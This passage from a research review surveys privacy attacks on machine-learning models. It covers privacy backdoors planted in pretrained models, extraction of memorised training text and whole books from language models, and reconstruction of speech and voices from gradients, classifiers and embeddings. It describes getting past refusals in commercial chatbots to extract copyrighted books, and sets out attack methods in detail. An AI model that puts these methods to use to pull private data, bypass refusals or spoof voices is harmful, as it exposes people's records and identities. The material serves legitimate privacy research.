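An attacker might avoid this problem when a developer trains only a small classifier on embeddings from a large pretrained model. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) used the equation to recover image embeddings from such classifiers. For text, an attacker could try to turn the recovered embeddings back into text with an attack such as Vec2Text. The embeddings would have to be accurate enough to reveal the wording, and the attacker would have to find the good ones among many candidates. The search in the image paper produced 25,000 to 50,000 for each model.

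An attacker can read whole training examples from a classifier's parameters if they alter the model before fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, added units to pretrained models before a victim downloaded and fine-tuned the models. Each unit was designed to respond to very few training inputs. When an input $x$ activates a unit, the training step changes the unit's weights by $-\eta g x$ and its bias by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output. An attacker who knows the original weights and bias can divide the weight change by the bias change to obtain $x$.

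The training step that stores an input in a unit usually switches the unit off, so later training doesn't overwrite the input. In BERT, the units also have to respond together to all the tokens of one text, or they would store single words from different texts. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from image and text classifiers this way. The parameters of a text classifier can therefore hold complete private texts through an entire fine-tuning run, but these experiments used tampered models and don't show how much an untampered model retains.

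## How much training text has been extracted from language models

Researchers have extracted entire novels from language models, but in tests, models usually reproduce no more than two or three percent of passages chosen at random from their training data. The text they reproduce most reliably is famous and probably appeared in that data many times. This weakens the argument that extraction has already revealed the leaks that inversion would have found, because private records are rarely famous and many appear only once.

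Training data is easier to extract from a language model than from a classifier because a language model gives a separate probability for each token. An attacker looking for a nine-digit number can search for it one digit at a time, using the probabilities to pick promising digits, whereas a classifier's scores give little guidance of this kind.

### How researchers measure extraction

Nicholas Carlini and co-authors introduced a measure called exposure in 2019, for models trained on canaries. Each canary is a fixed sentence that contains a random secret, such as a nine-digit number. After training, the tester ranks every possible number by the probability the model gives to the sentence containing it. If $R$ is the set of possible secrets and $s$ is the true one, then

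$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

A nine-digit secret has a billion possible values, so if it ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits. If the model has learned nothing about the secret, its rank is random, and its exposure is 1 bit or less about half the time. A secret with an exposure of 10 bits ranks about 977,000th. The model has clearly retained something about it, but an attacker would still need almost a million guesses. Exposure can therefore detect memorisation well before anyone could extract the secret, although it only works for secrets with a known format.

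For ordinary text, researchers usually take a 100-token passage from the training data and give the model the first 50 tokens. The model continues with the most probable token at each step, and the test succeeds if its next 50 tokens match the passage exactly. This shows what someone who knew the right opening could recover, but it is not a realistic attack because the tester already has the passage.

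The test can miss memorised text because it checks only one continuation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The most probable continuation from Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, differed slightly from the book, so the test missed the passage. But the model had a 14% chance of producing the exact words if it chose its tokens at random according to their probabilities.

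Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. The probability $p$ of the exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which a tester can compute in a single pass without generating any text. The chance that the continuation appears at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, the passage has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in about 3,000. Researchers often count a passage as extractable if the chance per attempt, $p$, is at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it may seem, because to reach it on a 50-token continuation the model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

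A copy with one word changed can reveal as much as an exact one. However, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens, even with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens. Rather than checking them all, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues keep about 20 of the most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close to the original. This total is a minimum because the search can miss some variants. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, counting near copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

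### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2 without starting from known passages. They generated 600,000 samples and used membership inference to pick 1,800 that looked memorised. They needed web searches and help from OpenAI, which had the training data, to confirm which of these were memorised. About a third of the 1,800 samples (604) contained memorised training text.

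In 2023, Milad Nasr and co-authors extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT for about $200. The standard extraction test works badly on chatbots because they answer a prompt instead of continuing it, but this attack made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and produce memorised text. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they searched a large collection of web text for exact matches of at least 50 tokens with ChatGPT's output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

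Both counts depend on how many samples the attackers generated and what they could check those samples against. The counts establish that the models leaked training text, but not how much of it the models had memorised.

### Whole books in open models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages and calculated its coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable 50-token continuation.

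Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much the reproducible share differed between *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. The columns give the share of each book covered by passages that the model had at least a 1% or a 50% chance of reproducing per attempt.

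| Model | Book | 1% chance or more | 50% chance or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Each test supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage alone doesn't mean that someone could obtain the whole book. But Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues also generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B after supplying only the book's first few words.

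Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. Half of the 200 were chosen at random, and the rest included many popular titles, so heavily memorised books are probably rarer in Books3 as a whole.

### Whole books in commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. As a control, they also tried a book published after the models' training data ended. They gave each model a short opening from the book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted text as extracted only if it was in the right order and part of a passage of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

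| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest nearly exact passage | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models. Each figure comes from a single run, and they chose different settings for each model to extract as much as they could. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 to start the extraction, but not in Gemini or Grok.

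GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusals, which can hide memorised text. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues extracted more when they started again from the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

They extracted four complete books from Claude with only small differences from the originals, but most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Even a small share can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that they extracted from Grok is about 3,700 words. They extracted nothing from any model for one of the 13 older books or for the control.

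The results are weak evidence about books in general, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorised. No one appears to have published comparable tests of the leading models of 2026.

### Checking that the output is training text

A model can reproduce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because some sentences are easy to predict. To guard against this, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested how much the length matters by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from entries written after that data ended.

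With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be lucky predictions. With 50-token continuations, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 new passages, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

They also turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester computes the probability of a suspected training passage and of $N$ comparable passages that the model has never seen. If $k$ of the unseen passages have a probability at least as high as the suspected one, then

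$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{N+1}$$

If the model had not seen the suspected passage either, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a small $\hat{p}$ is evidence of memorisation. With 5,000 unseen passages, $\hat{p}$ can't be lower than about 0.02%.

The comparison also identifies methods that would "extract" almost any text. Some researchers search for a prompt that makes the model output a particular text, and call the text memorised if it is longer than the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method also worked for a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

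A similar problem affects a larger claim about commercial models. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand plot summaries into full prose. They reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They also reported that coverage of Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl* rose from 6.2% before fine-tuning to about 35% for each of the three models.

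Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this kind of coverage counts every run of five matching words, pooled from 100 outputs per excerpt of the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. A good writer given the right names, events and distinctive words in the right order would reproduce some short phrases by chance. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

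A control in the original experiments supports this objection. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on synthetic stories instead of real novels, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest exact match stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues did not test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage to expect without memorisation.

Some outputs matched a book for more than 460 words, and Cooper accepts such long matches as genuine extraction. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal text that a model memorised earlier, but the 85–90% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

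Cooper also co-wrote the studies of open models, commercial models and Wikipedia passages described above, so much of the recent evidence comes from overlapping teams that apply the same standards. Those standards are stricter than most, and control tests support them. When Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested Llama models on books published in 2025, they found nothing extractable except copyright notices and popular quotations.

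### Memorised text that is out of reach

Models memorise far more than anyone could extract by repeated sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. For each pair, they removed quotations of older text from the newer book, then used the probability of its most probable remaining 50-token continuation as a threshold. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen.

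The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had probabilities above the threshold for that book, which is evidence that the model had memorised them. But only 12.3% of the book was extractable within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if near copies count. At a thousand attempts per second, it would take almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of extracting a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$.

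A threshold based on a single newer book could be too low, since another book might contain more predictable passages. However, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* remained above the threshold even after Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues multiplied the threshold by 100,000. They also found almost no evidence that the model had memorised *Killer Instinct*, one of the four older books they tested, so their method doesn't find memorisation in every book.

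An attacker with the model's parameters can do more than sample at random. The search by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues can find some improbable passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples. An attacker who already suspects that a particular text was in the training data can also compute its probability directly, which amounts to membership inference. An attacker who has neither a suspected text nor a good way to search cannot feasibly extract most of this memorised text.

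### Why models memorise some texts and not others

Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data, because each time a model trains on a passage, it becomes slightly better at predicting it. Nikhil Kandpal and co-authors found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. This probably helps explain the difference between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, since copies of famous books and quotations from them appear all over the web, but nobody has counted how often each book appeared in Llama's training data.

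Larger models also tend to memorise more. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which extraction increased consistently with both model size and repetition. The pattern doesn't hold for every text. In the table above, Pythia 12B has higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B at the 50% level, although both figures are tiny.

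A longer opening can make more text extractable because it leaves fewer plausible continuations. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tried openings of 25 to 800 tokens on Llama 3.1 70B. Longer openings revealed more memorised text, but the gains shrank, and large parts of some books remained unextractable. For a novel published after the model was trained, no opening length made any text extractable except the copyright notice.

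A model's size also limits how much it can store. John Morris and co-authors estimated in 2025 that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much information about the strings the models retained.

If the same rate applies to Llama 3.1 70B, it can store about 250 billion bits, or 32 gigabytes. Its training data contained about 15 trillion tokens. If storing a token takes only three bits, because the model can already predict which words usually follow one another, the model has room for about 0.6% of that data. A novel of 100,000 tokens would use only about a millionth of the model's capacity. Limited capacity therefore prevents a model from memorising most of its training data, but the model could still memorise any given text.

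A model's limited capacity offers even less protection to small fine-tuning datasets. BERT's basic version has 110 million parameters, which could hold about 400 million bits at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Ten thousand posts of 200 tokens each would take about 30 million bits without compression, so a text classifier based on BERT may have room for all its private training data. It may not memorize the data, though, because training a classifier doesn't reward it for predicting every word.

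### Fine-tuning data and diffusion models

The data used to adapt a language model to a task is the private text most comparable to a classifier's training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Federico Barbero and co-authors reported that models readily reproduce data from post-training, the later stage that teaches them to follow instructions and solve problems. They compared embeddings, which represent the meaning of text, and estimated that comparing exact wording would have missed at least nine tenths of the matches. However, matches in meaning need careful controls because many exercises and instructions resemble one another.

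Luo and colleagues tested whether language models reveal contact details from emails they were trained on. They compared an ordinary language model with diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same general text, then trained both for one pass on the Enron emails. They also tested LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, after the same pass on the emails.

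An email address or phone number counted as extractable if the model, given the preceding 100 tokens, had at least a 50% chance of producing it exactly within 10,000 attempts.

| Model | Email addresses extracted, out of 3,000 | Phone numbers extracted, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 1.1 billion parameters | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion model, 1.1 billion parameters, one token per step | 16 | 0 |
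| LLaDA, one token per step | 179 | 23 |
| LLaDA, all tokens in one step | 9 | 7 |

The number of steps matters because a diffusion model that fills every blank at once predicts each token independently of the others, so it may combine parts of different addresses. When it fills one blank at a time, each correct token helps it predict the next.

Luo and colleagues conclude that diffusion language models leak substantially less than ordinary ones. But their test suits ordinary models because it supplies only the text before the secret, and a diffusion model can also use the text after it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a test that uses the later text too, including attempts to recover a user's private prompt from the model's known response.

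The threshold is also loose enough to be met by guessing. If a model produced the first six digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly and the other four at random, it would have a 63% chance of producing the full number within 10,000 attempts. Email addresses can be even easier to guess, since many companies build them from employees' names. Some of the 213 addresses may therefore have been guessed rather than memorised. Comparing this result with the model's success on addresses that were not in its training data would settle the question.

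The ordinary model revealed only five of 3,000 phone numbers, even with a generous threshold and 100 tokens of the real email. A larger model or more passes over the data would probably have increased that number. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, however, describes phone numbers and email addresses as particularly vulnerable because of their distinctive formats.

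### What extraction misses

Most successful extractions recovered text that appeared many times in the training data, so they provide little evidence about records that appear once. Carlini and colleagues extracted some random-looking strings from GPT-2 that came from a single document, but each string appeared at least ten times in that document. The Enron experiment used only one pass over the emails, but signatures and quoted replies probably repeated many of the addresses. A hospital that fine-tunes a model usually makes several passes over its notes, so even a record that appears once in the notes would be repeated during training. Results from web text may therefore underestimate the risk to private fine-tuning data.

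Extraction tests also miss paraphrases. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered no passage long enough to count, yet the model retold the opening scene with the right characters and events. Near-copy measures allow only a few changed words, so they miss retellings like this one. This matters more for private data than for novels, because a paraphrase that reveals someone's diagnosis does as much harm as the original sentence. But a loose match is weaker evidence of memorisation, since a model might guess a common diagnosis from the rest of the record.

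Extraction requires a model that generates text, but exposure only requires a way to rank possible secrets, so it can also be measured on models that don't generate text. In Elmahdy and Salem's attack on text classifiers, the best average rank for part of a social security number corresponds to roughly 10 bits of exposure, out of a maximum of about 14. A canary made of unrelated words, with the same number of copies, had an exposure of only about 2 bits. The higher figure may partly reflect how easy the number was to guess.

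## Reconstructing speech from classifiers, gradients and embeddings

Attackers have recovered short voice commands from training gradients well enough for a separate program to recognise the speaker. Attacks on trained speaker recognisers have recovered less. The main one produced audio that the recogniser attributed to the target speaker but human listeners seldom did. Speech is continuous, so discreteness can't explain why there are few attacks on speech models. Speech does differ from images in that recordings are long and most speech models don't take the raw recording as input.

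### What speech models read

A digital recording is a waveform, a series of air-pressure measurements taken thousands of times per second. Software usually converts the waveform into a more compact form before a model processes it. It cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and uses a Fourier transform to break each frame into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the point in its cycle where it starts). A spectrogram keeps the magnitudes and discards the phases.

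A mel-spectrogram merges the frequencies into a few dozen bands, which are narrower at low pitches, where human hearing is more precise. To compute mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), software takes the logarithm of the energy in each of these bands and applies a cosine transform. The result is a short list of numbers for each frame that describes the overall shape of the spectrum.

An attacker who recovers these features still has to turn them into sound. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes phase as fundamental to accurate reconstruction. The usual way to estimate it is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which guesses the phases, builds a waveform and computes its spectrogram. It then keeps the new phases, restores the known magnitudes and repeats the process. This can work because the frames overlap, so most combinations of phases would be inconsistent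 with the magnitudes in neighbouring frames.

### Voices from speaker recognisers

Speaker recognisers are the closest audio equivalent of face recognisers. In *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition*, Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) attacked SincNet, a recogniser trained on 462 speakers. SincNet reads raw waveforms, so they did not have to estimate missing phases. They had white-box access and adapted the attack Fredrikson and colleagues used on faces.

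The attack adjusts the recording in chunks of 3,200 samples, or 200 milliseconds. Standard inversion inverts each chunk separately. In sliding inversion, the attacker inverts the first chunk, writes the result back into the recording and moves forward by 500 samples. The next chunk then contains 2,700 already adjusted samples and 500 samples of the original noise. The search therefore starts closer to a speech-like wave.

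With standard inversion, the model assigned about 54% of the samples to the right speaker. Sliding inversion raised this to as much as 90%, or 418 of the 462 speakers. Success depended heavily on the starting noise, and even sliding inversion succeeded less than 9% of the time when the attack started from a constant signal.

Pizzi and colleagues evaluated these samples with the same model they had attacked. This is a weaker test than the second classifier used for faces, because the attack had directly raised the attacked model's score. They write that the samples don't necessarily sound like speech and don't sound very close to the original speaker.

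Their other measure, the distance between voice embeddings, supports this. SincNet represents each voice as an embedding called a d-vector, and real recordings of the same speaker were 0.19 apart on average. The successful reconstructions were about 0.75 from the speaker's real recordings with sliding inversion and 0.79 with standard inversion. Sliding inversion raised the success rate by 36 percentage points but barely brought the voices closer to the real ones. The attack recovered no words, and in most cases probably no recognisable voice either.

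Pizzi and colleagues also fed the reconstructions into a voice-cloning program. They thought a few of the resulting samples resembled the original speaker, but they were the only listeners. With 462 speakers to choose from, a few resemblances could arise by chance.

Searching over pixels had failed in a similar way on deep face recognisers before attackers began to use image generators. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a speech generator to attack speaker verification systems, which compare a recording with the stored embedding of an enrolled person and accept it if the similarity score is high enough. The attacker could submit recordings and see the scores, but had no recording of the victim and no access to the model's parameters. This attack targets a stored voice, since the enrolled person need not have been in the training data.

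Their generator is a text-to-speech model that takes an embedding of a voice and speaks in that voice. They fine-tuned it until their own speaker recogniser gave its speech nearly the same embedding as the one it was given. They also trained it to preserve how similar speakers are to one another, which helped the attack work on other recognisers. The generator always speaks the same text, so its output contains nothing the victim said.

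Without the target's parameters, the attacker can't compute a gradient directly, so they make small random changes, see which ones raise the score, and estimate the best direction from the results. The table compares three things the attacker could adjust this way, averaged over five target systems. The standard threshold is where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Query counts cover successful attacks only.

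| What the attacker adjusts | Accepted, standard threshold | Queries | Accepted, strict threshold | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw waveform | 100% | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 |
| Input to an ordinary text-to-speech model | 97.0% | 4,400 | 72.6% | 11,000 |
| Input to the fine-tuned generator | 100% | 300 | 100% | 800 |

The waveform search always succeeded, even though nothing required its output to sound like speech. An unrestricted search can probably find patterns that raise the score without imitating the victim, as happens with faces. The ordinary text-to-speech model succeeded less often, perhaps partly because it can't produce most of those patterns. Hwang and colleagues attribute its failures to a mismatch between the model's inputs and the features that distinguish speakers.

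A second version of the attack gives better evidence that the scores reveal a voice. The attacker submits only 50 recordings, chosen in advance so that their embeddings are nearly perpendicular. If $F$ is the attacker's own recogniser and $x$ is the victim's unknown embedding in that recogniser, the score for recording $v_i$ is roughly

$$s_i \approx \langle F(v_i),\, x\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how closely two embeddings align. If the embeddings $F(v_i)$ were exactly perpendicular and had length 1, the attacker could estimate $x$ by multiplying each embedding by its score and adding the results. The generator then turns the estimate into speech.

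The five systems accepted between 62% and 92% of the resulting recordings at the standard threshold, and between 17% and 60% at the strict one. At the standard threshold, they accepted at most 16% of the recordings that an ordinary text-to-speech model made from the same estimates. The attacker never adjusted the audio to raise the target's score, so patterns peculiar to the target are a less likely explanation for the acceptances. However, acceptance by an automated system doesn't establish that a person would recognise the voice.

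Hwang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks lacked a good way to turn embeddings back into speech, which supports the explanation based on tools. They also note that this kind of attack has received less attention for voices than for faces or fingerprints.

Kapoor and colleagues listed only one inversion attack on audio, possibly because some of the relevant research is labelled differently. For example, their list of impersonation attacks includes Voxstructor, which synthesises a victim's voice using the embeddings a system returns.

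### Commands and voices from gradients

Li, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, recovered whole recordings from gradients. They attacked a small network that learns to recognise ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". Each attack used the gradient a client had computed on a single one-second recording.

The attacker first recovers the features by gradient matching, with a penalty on large differences between neighbouring values, as in some image attacks. They then turn the features into a waveform with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. If the model takes MFCCs as input, the attacker has to convert them back into an approximate mel-spectrogram before using Griffin-Lim.

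Compact features make the first stage easier. One second of sound contains 16,000 samples, but the network takes only 1,024 numbers as input. Its gradient has about 1.6 million values, so the attacker has far more known values than unknowns.

The table shows results for 400 recordings. Intelligibility is a standard score based on comparison with the original recording, and higher is better. For the last column, a separate speaker verification model compared the reconstruction with the original.

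| Features the network reads | Intelligibility, rebuilt from the true features | Intelligibility, rebuilt from the gradient | Accepted as the same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-spectrogram | 0.81 | 0.80 | 90.5% |
| MFCCs | 0.79 | 0.43 | 2.5% |

With mel-spectrograms, the attack recovered the command, the voice and an approximate waveform, even though mel-spectrograms omit phase. Reconstructing the audio from the gradient was almost as accurate as reconstructing it from the true features, so nearly all the remaining error came from converting features into sound.

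Missing phase doesn't explain the poor result for MFCCs either, since mel-spectrograms also lack it. The true MFCCs produced speech almost as intelligible as the true mel-spectrograms did, so the attack failed because it didn't find the right coefficients. Li and colleagues suggest it didn't find them because the coefficients vary widely and small errors in them cause large errors in the sound. A better search might therefore recover speech from MFCCs too.

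The speaker test is more convincing here than in the attack on SincNet, because this attack did not optimize for the verification model's score. The classes were ordinary words that carried no information about the speaker, but the gradient still exposed the voice, much as gradients from sentiment classifiers expose whole sentences.

### Speakers and words from longer sentences

Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021) had already recovered useful MFCCs in *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, which attacked DeepSpeech, a model that transcribes speech. DeepSpeech's loss adds up the probabilities of every way to align the letters of a transcript with the frames of a recording. Standard gradient matching would require the second derivatives of this loss, which are impractical to compute. The attacker instead tries random changes to individual frames and keeps those that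 bring the dummy gradient closer to the real one.

The experiment used 600 recordings of one to four seconds, and each took three to six hours to reconstruct. A speaker identification model then compared the recovered MFCCs with public recordings of 2,484 people. It named the right speaker 34% of the time, against 42% with the original features. MFCCs therefore don't reliably hide a speaker's identity. The attack did not produce a waveform.

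It also didn't recover any words, because the attacker already knew the transcript. The attacker knew the exact length of the recording too. In a test on 20 recordings, the attack never identified the speaker when it used a random transcript, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 35% when the assumed length was ten frames too long.

All these experiments used an untrained model. For clips of one to two seconds, accuracy also fell when the gradient combined several recordings, from 40% for a single recording to 19% for a batch of four and 5% for a batch of eight. After eight training steps on one recording, accuracy was still 24.5%, although that test used a less thorough search.

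Dropout almost completely stopped the attack. When training switched off 10% of the neurons at random, the attack identified only 0.8% of speakers, and the model's transcripts stayed about as accurate. But Dang and colleagues did not try to work out which neurons were off, which the later GRAB attack does for text. They expect this to be hard for speech because each frame usually has its own pattern of dropped neurons. Noise of the kind used in differential privacy also stopped the attack, but the amount required raised the model's word error rate on clear recordings from 10.5% to 19.6%.

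The gradient can reveal the words as well. In a second paper from the same year, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training*, attacked a recogniser that writes its transcript as word pieces from a vocabulary of about 16,000. The last layer multiplies a vector $h_i$ by a matrix $W$ to produce one logit for each word piece. For a transcript of $S$ pieces, the gradient of $W$ is, apart from a constant factor,

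$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{S} h_i^{\top} g_i$$

Here $h_i$ and $g_i$ are row vectors, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at position $i$, with one entry for each word piece. Only the entry for the correct piece is negative, because training raises the correct logit and lowers all the others.

The attacker sees only the sum, but can test each word piece by checking whether some weighted combination of the rows of $\Delta W$ is negative for that piece alone. If the transcript is short enough, every piece in it passes, and few others do. As in DAGER, the attacker can check every entry because the vocabulary is fixed.

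Dang and colleagues tested 402 recordings with transcripts of up to 50 characters. They recovered the exact set of word pieces 98.8% of the time from an untrained model and 93.3% of the time from a trained one. When an update combined eight training steps, each on a different recording, they did so only 16% of the time. They could also put the pieces in order by combining this method with gradient matching. The attack recovers words but not the speaker's voice. It targeted a different kind of recogniser from the attack on speaker identity, so the two results don't show that an attacker could recover both the words and the speaker's identity from the same model.

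An attacker may not need to reconstruct any speech to learn whose speech trained a model. *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models* (2021) examines speech recognisers that clients had adapted to individual speakers during federated learning. The attacker sees the adapted models and compares how they respond to unrelated recordings. The better of two attacks had an equal error rate of about 1%, meaning it wrongly linked about 1% of different-speaker pairs and missed about 1% of same-speaker pairs. It needed no recordings of the target speakers and recovered no sound or words. Because speakers can be linked this easily, researchers may have had less reason to reconstruct their recordings.

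### Recordings of more than a few seconds

Longer recordings give the attacker more numbers to recover. In the attack on DeepSpeech, the share of speakers identified fell to 24% for the longest clips, which lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds. *How to Recover Long Audio Sequences Through Gradient Inversion Attack* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2025) reports much longer reconstructions, including one of 139 seconds. The attack divides the mel-spectrogram into segments, reconstructs them in parallel by gradient matching, joins them and converts the result into sound.

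Attackers who knew a small classification network and saw its gradients could reconstruct spectrograms of single speech recordings almost exactly. The average cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

Zeng and Rudzicz measured how well their attack recovered words and voices only for batches of recordings. They ran the original and recovered recordings through a transcription program and compared the transcripts. With 16 recordings in each batch, the word error rate was 18.9% for Common Voice, a collection of sentences recorded by volunteers, and 40.9% for LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The recovered clips scored 0.52 for Common Voice and 0.23 for LibriSpeech on the usual measure of voice similarity. The attack therefore preserved many of the words in the audiobooks but much less of the voice.

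However, a real attacker couldn't carry out the batch attack as described, because it works partly by minimising the difference between the reconstruction and the true spectrogram, which the attacker doesn't have. The attack also assumes that the client computed the gradient on the segments themselves. A client that trained on a whole recording would send one gradient for all of it, and Zeng and Rudzicz don't explain how an attacker would divide this between the segments. Their results for single recordings don't depend on the true spectrogram, but they also leave open how to divide the gradient. It therefore remains unclear whether an attacker could recover minutes of speech from an ordinary federated-learning update.

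Researchers who attack speech models have overlooked earlier work too. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Acoustic Signals*, written for a 2024 conference, is described in its abstract as the first exploration of such attacks on sound, although Dang and colleagues and Li and colleagues had already published theirs. IEEE excluded the paper from distribution because nobody presented it at the conference.

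### What audio embeddings retain

Some systems send a server embeddings or activations instead of recordings. In split recognition systems, for example, a device runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. InverCRS, a 2025 attack by Xianglong Zhang and co-authors, uses a generative model to recover audio from these intermediate activations. Glytsos and McFee (2026) cite it in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?* as an attack that recovers audio, without distinguishing between words and voice. Like the attacks on text activations, InverCRS recovers users' input, not training data.

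They also cite two 2021 papers that they don't describe as attacks. One reconstructs speech from the intermediate features of a neural network. The other turns compact speech representations back into sound and examines whether the words, intonation and speaker's identity survive. Work on inverting speech representations therefore exists outside the privacy literature, much as similar work in computer vision did before the first privacy attacks on images.

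Glytsos and McFee compared how much sound an attacker could recover from the embeddings that four audio encoders produce. They trained a version of the same music generator for each type of embedding, using about 220,000 tracks, and then reconstructed five-second clips of other tracks from their embeddings. The attacker needs the embedding and enough access to the encoder to produce pairs of sounds and embeddings for training, but doesn't need the encoder's gradients.

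To measure success, they checked whether each reconstruction's closest match among 26,367 real clips, including the original, was the original. Random choice would succeed 0.004% of the time. CLAP learns to match sounds with written descriptions, while EnCodec compresses audio so that it can be rebuilt.

| Encoder and form of embedding | Numbers per five-second clip | Original is the closest match |
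|---|---|---|
| VGGish, a sound classifier | about 800 | 0.4% |
| CLAP, one embedding for the clip | 512 | 0.6% |
| CLAP, one embedding per second | 2,560 | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt, a sound classifier, averaged over frequencies | about 13,000 | 9.4% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept separate | about 90,000 | 35.2% |
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% |

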